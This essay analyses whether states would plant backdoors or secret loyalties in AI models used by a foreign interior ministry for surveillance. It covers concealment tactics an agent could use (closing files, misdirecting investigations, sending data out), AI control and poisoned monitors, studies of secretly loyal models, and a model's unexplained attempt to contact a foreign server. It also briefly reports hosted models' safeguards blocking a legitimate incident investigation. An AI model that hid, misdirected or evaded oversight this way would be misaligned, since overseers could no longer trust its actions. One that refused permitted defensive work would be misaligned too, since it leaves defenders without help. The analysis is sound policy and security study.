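If the ministry keeps logs and learns that its model gave a low score to a message about a real attack, it can search them for messages with similar wording and run those through a second model. Storage would be cheap, since 5 million messages a day at about a kilobyte each come to less than 2 terabytes a year. But the archive would be valuable to foreign spies, and it would let the police search people's old messages for things that nobody considered suspicious at the time.

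Restoring an earlier version of the model helps if a recent update introduced the backdoor. If the maker planted it in the original weights, every version the ministry has fine-tuned from them may contain it. The ministry would then have to go back to an older model or to keyword filters and manual review, and would screen fewer messages until it found a replacement.

Retraining on the system's own decisions could reinforce a backdoor that hides messages. When the model flags too much, reviewers can mark the false flags, and their corrections may weaken the backdoor in the next version. But reviewers don't see the messages the model misses, so they can't correct those errors. If the ministry treats unflagged messages as examples of harmless ones, it will teach the new model to ignore the same messages. Even a replacement trained from scratch could learn this from the old model's records.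 To prevent this, the ministry would have to exclude unreviewed decisions from the training data, which would leave it with far fewer examples.

### When the model can act

A model that only scores messages does harm through the people who act on its scores, but an AI agent could suspend an account, change a police record or unlock a door by itself. Some enforcement is already automated. ASPI describes tools that restrict accounts or slow down their posting, and a moderation system from the technology company Tencent that gives users risk scores and increases the penalties for repeated violations.

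Suppose the ministry lets an agent suspend the account behind every flagged message. If the trigger were the common phrase and each message came from a different account, the agent would suspend about 2,100 accounts an hour. If officials took three hours to stop it, more than 6,000 people would lose their accounts. The ministry could restore the accounts fairly easily, but not a deleted record, and it could not undo an arrest the agent had ordered.

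An agent can also conceal what it has done in ways that a scoring model can't. It might close a case file, mark a report as a duplicate or assign an investigation to an office with no staff for it. If it can send emails or share records with other agencies, it has a way to send information out, which the isolated scoring model lacked. Giving an agent more authority can therefore undo some of the protection the ministry gained by disconnecting its machines.

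The ministry could limit the agent to 100 suspensions an hour, which would reduce the number of accounts suspended in three hours from more than 6,000 to 300. It could also require a person to approve anything irreversible, and it could store the logs where the agent cannot change them. These measures work whether or not anyone has found the backdoor, but they slow the agent down and require the staff the ministry may have hoped to replace.

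Banerjee and Aarne favour a broader version of this approach, known as AI control. Because nobody may ever be certain that a model is clean, AI control aims to detect and block bad actions while the model is running. The monitor also needs protection. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests, and recommends getting monitoring tools and the models they monitor from different sources.

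Replacing police officers with AI agents also removes a human check on the ruler. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators rely on other people to maintain their power, and argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Officers can refuse an order, delay it or question it, which may be the last protection available to the people they police. The ruler loses protection too, because a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit many officers one by one but might need to compromise only one model.

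### Could an enforcement agent be secretly loyal?

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to secretly favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models were supposed to encourage extreme action, including violence. Otherwise they were supposed to behave normally.

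All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the test conversations in which it should have appeared. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the right conditions, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never exposed the loyalty by questioning the models or by having them complete leading passages. When auditors knew the name, direct questions exposed it in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts.

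In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include secret geopolitical loyalties, and does not disclose it when asked directly.

A loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger describe would be useful to a saboteur but not ideal. If it worked 70 per cent of the time, the ministry would still flag three in ten of the messages that the supplier state wanted it to miss. It would also leave more evidence than a rare fixed trigger. If 10,000 messages a day resembled the ones the saboteur wanted to hide, a model with a 2 per cent error rate would mishandle 200 of them for no benefit, and an auditor might notice.

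A fixed trigger was also much easier to plant than the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's comparison backdoor worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the training set for the loyalty contained about 60,000 conversations. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argued that a model would need substantially more data to learn to pursue someone's interests in unfamiliar situations. A reader objected that a large model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is and what it wants, so a little training might be enough to make it act on this. The author accepted that the model would not need to learn those facts but maintained that teaching it to adopt the Party's interests as a goal would still be harder than teaching it to respond to a trigger. The experiment supports the author so far, though its models were small and one that had already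 learned more might need fewer examples.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated an agent that judges for itself when to help a foreign state and how to do it without being caught. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce one, and Banerjee and Aarne think models may soon gain the necessary abilities. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets three conditions for a loyalty that could cause a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to instil the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough capability and access to act on it. The essay considers the first condition met or nearly met and the second the least certain. Its examples for the third include the ability to automate AI research or control physical systems on a large scale.

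An enforcement agent could do serious harm well before it met that last standard. To protect a foreign spy, it would only need to recognise a relevant case and close the file, and the ministry would already have given it permission to close files. A narrow loyalty of this sort looks feasible with 2026 models, although no published experiment has tested one in a police system.

The ministry would find an agent loyal to another country harder to investigate than one with a fixed trigger. The messages that a fixed trigger hides share some wording or circumstance, and investigators can search the logs for it. A loyal agent might close one file, delay another and misdirect a third, even if the three had no wording in common. Investigators would have to compare its decisions by who benefited, and they would first need to suspect the right country.

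## Would planting a backdoor be worth the cost to the supplier state?

A supplier state would have to weigh a gain it may never collect against costs it may have to pay anyway. In a simple model, planting a backdoor is worthwhile if this sum is positive:

p × B − K − q × L

Here p is the chance that every condition for success holds, B is the value of success, and K is the cost of preparing the attack. The chance that somebody exposes the backdoor is q, and L is what the supplier loses if that happens. Exposure can come before the attack, after it, or without any attack, so the supplier can lose L even if the plan achieves nothing.

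An attempt against the hypothetical interior ministry needs six things to be true together. The supplier takes care of the first by planting the behaviour, which leaves five: the ministry adopts the model, the backdoor survives retraining and escapes testing, the trigger arrives, and the changed score matters. If each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, then

p = 0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. The result depends heavily on the guess. At 80 per cent each, p would be 33 per cent. A maker can improve some of the odds by rehearsing, but it has little say in which model the ministry picks.

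The table puts invented numbers into the formula. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Chance of success | Value of success | Preparation | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ministry, in peacetime | 3.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 1% | 20,000 | −174 |
| Forty agencies, in peacetime | 3.1% each | 1,000 each | 5 | 5% | 20,000 | +245 |
| One ministry, in a war | 3.1% | 20,000 | 5 | 1% | 2,000 | +600 |

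With a single target in peacetime, the possible loss from exposure far outweighs every other factor, so the attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below about one in 760.

Targeting forty agencies looks better because the maker plants the backdoor once and an open-weight file can reach all of them. But a trigger that suits forty agencies is easier to find, and if the chance of exposure rose from 5 to 7 per cent, the expected gain would become an expected loss of $155 million. The attempts would also tend to fail together, since one researcher who finds the backdoor in the public file can spoil it everywhere. If the backdoor escapes detection either at all forty agencies or at none, there is a 54 per cent chance that no attempt succeeds.

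A small chance of success is easiest to justify when the potential gain is very large and the supplier has little left to lose, as in the last row. But the low figure for losses in that row assumes that customers in other countries would forgive the use of a backdoor in wartime. The supplier also has to plant the backdoor years before it knows whether there will be a war, and every year until then it risks exposure and the peacetime losses that would follow.

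### What the supplier could gain

Secret operations usually appeal to states because of their low cost. In *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value*, Maschmeyer (2021) treats hacking as a form of subversion, which takes few resources because it turns an adversary's own systems against it. But he argues that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control usually loses some of the other two. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges for enriching uranium, took at least five years to develop. Hackers who tried to disrupt Ukraine's 2014 election prepared in two months and overlooked the backups. NotPetya, self-spreading malware released in 2017, disrupted businesses in 65 countries and also hit Russia, the state behind it.

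A backdoor in an imported model would avoid some of the work of sabotage, because the ministry that adopts the model carries it into its own isolated network. But the model's maker would have poor control over the sabotage, since it never sees the target system.

A backdoor might also be ready in a crisis, when other operations are not. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argues that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. He was replying to Healey (2022), who argued in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer's low opinion of their usefulness ignored several key factors. A backdoor already in place would be quick to use, since an agent could send the trigger on the first day of an uprising or an invasion. But if the ministry's fine-tuning had damaged it, nobody could repair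 it in time. A general could reasonably treat it as a bonus, but should not build a plan that depends on it.

Some supplier states might want to help the people the ministry watches. The US government has long paid for tools that get round censorship, including the Tor network, and a backdoor that made a police model ignore dissidents' messages would serve a similar aim. But dissidents could not check a secret trigger the way people can read about Tor's weaknesses and choose whether to use it.

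Exposure could also bring the supplier some benefit. A ruler who learns that a foreign model hid messages from his police has reason to doubt every low score it gave, and perhaps the officials who bought it. This benefit would reduce L in the formula. But the effect may end once he buys a new model, and a frightened ruler may well order more arrests.

### What exposure would cost

The American chipmaker Nvidia made the commercial case against backdoors in August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about its chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that backdoors, and kill switches that disable chips remotely, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security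 officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

Nvidia had an interest in making this argument, because it wanted to sell chips in China and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, was also urging American policymakers to drop proposals to build tracking or disabling features into its hardware. The argument is still good. Reber's example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber adds that the mere existence of government backdoors undermined users' confidence. Clipper's backdoor was public from the start. A secret backdoor would cause no distrust until somebody found it, but customers would then also know that the supplier had deceived them.

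American developers would struggle to absorb such a shock. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading laboratories commercially fragile because they depend on continued market confidence. China would risk a position it has only just won. According to Fedasiuk, Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025.

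Governments would react too. Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of getting caught deters states from attacking American AI companies, because discovery would damage diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. A state that sabotaged its own exports would be easier to blame than an outside hacker, since it is publicly known who trained the model.

Customers wouldn't need proof of a backdoor to switch suppliers, so deniability would only partly protect the supplier. A planted flaw can look like bad training, and some customers would believe a denial or have nowhere else to go. Crypto AG kept selling machines to governments that had complained about them. But AI customers have more choice than those governments did, at least between American and Chinese models.

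### Other users, and people who know

Nvidia noted in its statement that its processors are also inside medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Open-weight models spread in the same way, and the supplier cannot tell who has them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with hosted American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that it then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but warns that a ban would have left an American company without a working defence. This spread is also a problem for a saboteur, because a model meant to mislead one police force may be protecting somebody else's network, possibly an ally's.

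A narrow trigger makes accidental activations rarer, but a widely used model could still have many of them. If a trigger occurs by chance in one of every 10 million inputs, and all the copies of a model together process a billion inputs a day, the backdoor will activate 100 times a day where it wasn't meant to. Most of those activations would do no harm, since a backdoor designed to lower police priority scores would have none to lower in a hospital, but each would give somebody a chance to notice the backdoor.

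A rival intelligence service or a criminal who learned the trigger could also use the backdoor, much as intruders took over a suspected backdoor in Juniper's firewalls.

The backdoor might also work only once. Hall and Rowe describe this common claim about cyberweapons in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, and list what the victim must do to stop the weapon working: detect the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon, and write and install a repair. Repairing a model would probably take longer, because nobody can reliably remove one unknown behaviour from the weights. But the ministry can switch the model off once it notices the attack, so a payload that swamped the reviewers would probably work for only a day, while one that buried a few messages might work for years.

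Cyberweapons lose value over time even if nobody discovers them. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets suggests that this may explain why states use them less than espionage tools. A model backdoor has a short life because buyers replace their models, as the PLA's interest in DeepSeek so soon after Llama suggests.

The people who plant a backdoor have to keep it secret for all that time. Suppose 20 employees and officials know, and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. Over five years, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. With five people, the chance falls to 22 per cent. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades, so 1 per cent may be too pessimistic. But even at 0.1 per cent a year, five people give a 2.5 per cent chance of a leak, far above the 0.13 per cent at which an attack on a single ministry breaks even.

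A government could deceive the company instead, by recruiting one engineer or by tampering with the training data from outside. Fewer people would know about the backdoor, but an outsider has less control over the result, and an engineer acting without authority could face criminal charges. Banerjee and Aarne note that in the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but courts have not tested the main computer-crime law against employees who subvert a model through their normal access.

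### Refusing supply, hacking and blaming a rival

A supplier that only wants to hurt the ministry could stop serving it. The American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 cut off most of the world for about three weeks without relying on any hidden behaviour. The order could not have affected a downloaded copy, and it also had drawbacks for the United States. President Macron of France warned that American companies could lose value if they cut off access, and said France would invest more in its own AI industry, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026).

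Investors seemed to expect Chinese companies to benefit. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Fights to Bring Most Powerful AI Models Back Online* reports that shares in the company behind Zhipu rose by as much as 48 per cent the following Monday, and MiniMax by nearly 8 per cent. The cut-off may not explain all of the gains, because Zhipu released GLM 5.2 at about the same time. An exposed backdoor would be harder to forgive than a cut-off, which is open and reversible and doesn't give anyone a false answer they believe.

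Ordinary hacking doesn't require the supplier state to tamper with its own products. Spies who can reach an interior ministry's machines could alter only that copy of the model, which removes the danger to hospitals and allies who use the same model. But getting into an isolated network may take years, so a backdoor in the public weights makes most sense against a target that is isolated, uses the supplier's model and has resisted other kinds of spying. Few targets meet all three conditions, though an interior ministry could.

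A state could also poison a competitor's model. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a poisoned American coding model, Chinese AI and software companies gain market share once the Americans discover the attack, so the commercial loss falls on the victim's industry. The attacker has less control over the training, so p is lower, but L may be close to zero or negative if nobody can trace the attack. For a government that cares mainly about its own companies, this is a better option than sabotaging their exports.

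### Suspicion without a backdoor

A supplier might get some of the benefit without planting a backdoor, if the adopting state merely fears there is one. The best recent example involves chips. In July 2025 the US government again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China. Within weeks, Fortune (2025) reports, China's internet regulator summoned the company over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, China cited information from American AI experts, which Nvidia disputed.

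Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Business Day (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and others why they needed the H20 when domestic chips were available. Huawei's best chips had roughly the same processing power as the H20, but they had the important disadvantage of less memory and slower access to it.

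Fear of a backdoor thus seems to have helped push Chinese buyers towards inferior hardware. Business Standard reports that officials also cited the H20's technical limits and a wish to favour Chinese makers such as Huawei, so the security worry may have been partly a pretext. The US government doesn't appear to have wanted this result, since it had just reopened the market for an American company.

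Models now attract the same kind of suspicion. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere reported that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a harmless test string to a server in Beijing during a security test. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and Cohere could not say whether anyone had intended it, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Other researchers thought the model had probably learned the behavior in training exercises that stored files on Alibaba's servers. The attempt would have failed on the ministry's isolated machines.

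The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* describes fuelling scepticism about Chinese models as an informal American strategy that has largely worked. Its evidence is the order removing DeepSeek from federal agencies, which shows that American officials acted on their doubts, but not that foreign buyers share them. Worldwide demand suggests that they do not, since Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

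If the ministry became suspicious, it could keep the model and check it more carefully. In the earlier example, sampling unflagged messages and reading everything that a second model flags would take about 80 reviewers on top of the existing 200. These checks would make the ministry slower or more expensive to run, but they would not help the people whose messages the first model missed, because the ministry would catch more of those messages.

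Or it could switch to a weaker domestic model. Suppose the foreign model flags 5,000 messages a day to find 1,600 that the police want, and the domestic one must flag 10,000 to find the same number. False flags would rise from 3,400 to 8,400 a day. A ministry with too few reviewers would miss more dissidents, which would slow repression, but a ministry that questions everyone it flags would question 5,000 more people a day without finding any more of the messages it wants. Police in Xinjiang have accepted large numbers of false flags, so the second outcome is a serious possibility.

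A state with its own model would also be harder to influence, because it would no longer have to fear that a foreign government will withdraw the next version or attach conditions to it. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

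Few states could follow that example with foundation models. Most would switch to the other supplier or use both, and according to an analysis in Lawfare, adopters hedge too deliberately for any one country to win outright. Suspicion of Chinese models would then help American suppliers, and vice versa, while the police would still have a capable model. Suspicion is therefore an unreliable way to slow repression, and over several years the supplier probably loses more influence from it than it gains.

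### Does the answer depend on the supplier?

The United States has less need of a backdoor than China, because its leading models are mostly hosted. It would also struggle to keep one secret. Anthropic publicly disputed the June order while complying with it, and the Pentagon had previously labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as The Daily Upside notes. A government would hesitate to share such a secret with a company it was fighting in public. The US also has many allies among its customers, and their trust is worth more than one successful operation against a hostile police force.

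China could get a company's cooperation more easily. Fedasiuk points to its 2017 National Intelligence Law, under which companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Its open-weight models can also run on isolated systems that hosted models can't reach. But China has used openness to win customers. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a product director at Z.ai as saying that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Tech Policy Press adds that people who build on Qwen may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. A single proven backdoor would confirm the warnings those people have heard from American officials.

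China may also have the least reason to plant a backdoor in the countries where it could do so most easily. A government that builds its police systems on Qwen is more likely to be friendly to Beijing, which would usually want those police to succeed. Beijing might still want a backdoor in case the government changed sides. American leaders have more reason to obstruct a repressive police force, but such a force has good reason to avoid American models.

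A smaller supplier, such as France with Mistral or Canada with Cohere, has fewer adopters, so a ministry worth targeting is less likely to choose its model. It may have only one important AI company, and exposure of a backdoor could destroy that company, which appeals to buyers partly because it is neither American nor Chinese. Smeets argues that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers. Small suppliers may have more to gain from being trusted. Willison (2025) reports the view of Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model OLMo, that doubts about Qwen give Western laboratories an opening, because nobody can rule out backdoors in a model whose training data is secret. Yet Crypto AG was so useful to the CIA because of a small country's reputation, and a larger power might try to exploit such a reputation again.

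### Law and ethics

International law discourages hidden sabotage but does not clearly forbid all of it. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts, with members from the United States and China, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions" in technology products. A binding rule forbids states to coerce one another in matters that each may decide for itself, which normally include policing, but lawyers could dispute whether causing a few low scores amounts to coercion. In a war, the supplier would also have to limit the harm to civilians, which is difficult when hospitals may be running the same model.

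The moral case depends on the payload. One that hides dissidents' messages from police who torture them is the easiest to defend, but the model cannot distinguish a dissident from someone planning a bombing who has learned the same phrase. A payload that falsely flags people is much harder to excuse, because confusing the police this way could send residents of a wrongly flagged village to prison. Those residents did not choose the model or agree to the sabotage, and a supplier that counts only its own losses in L ignores the harm to them.
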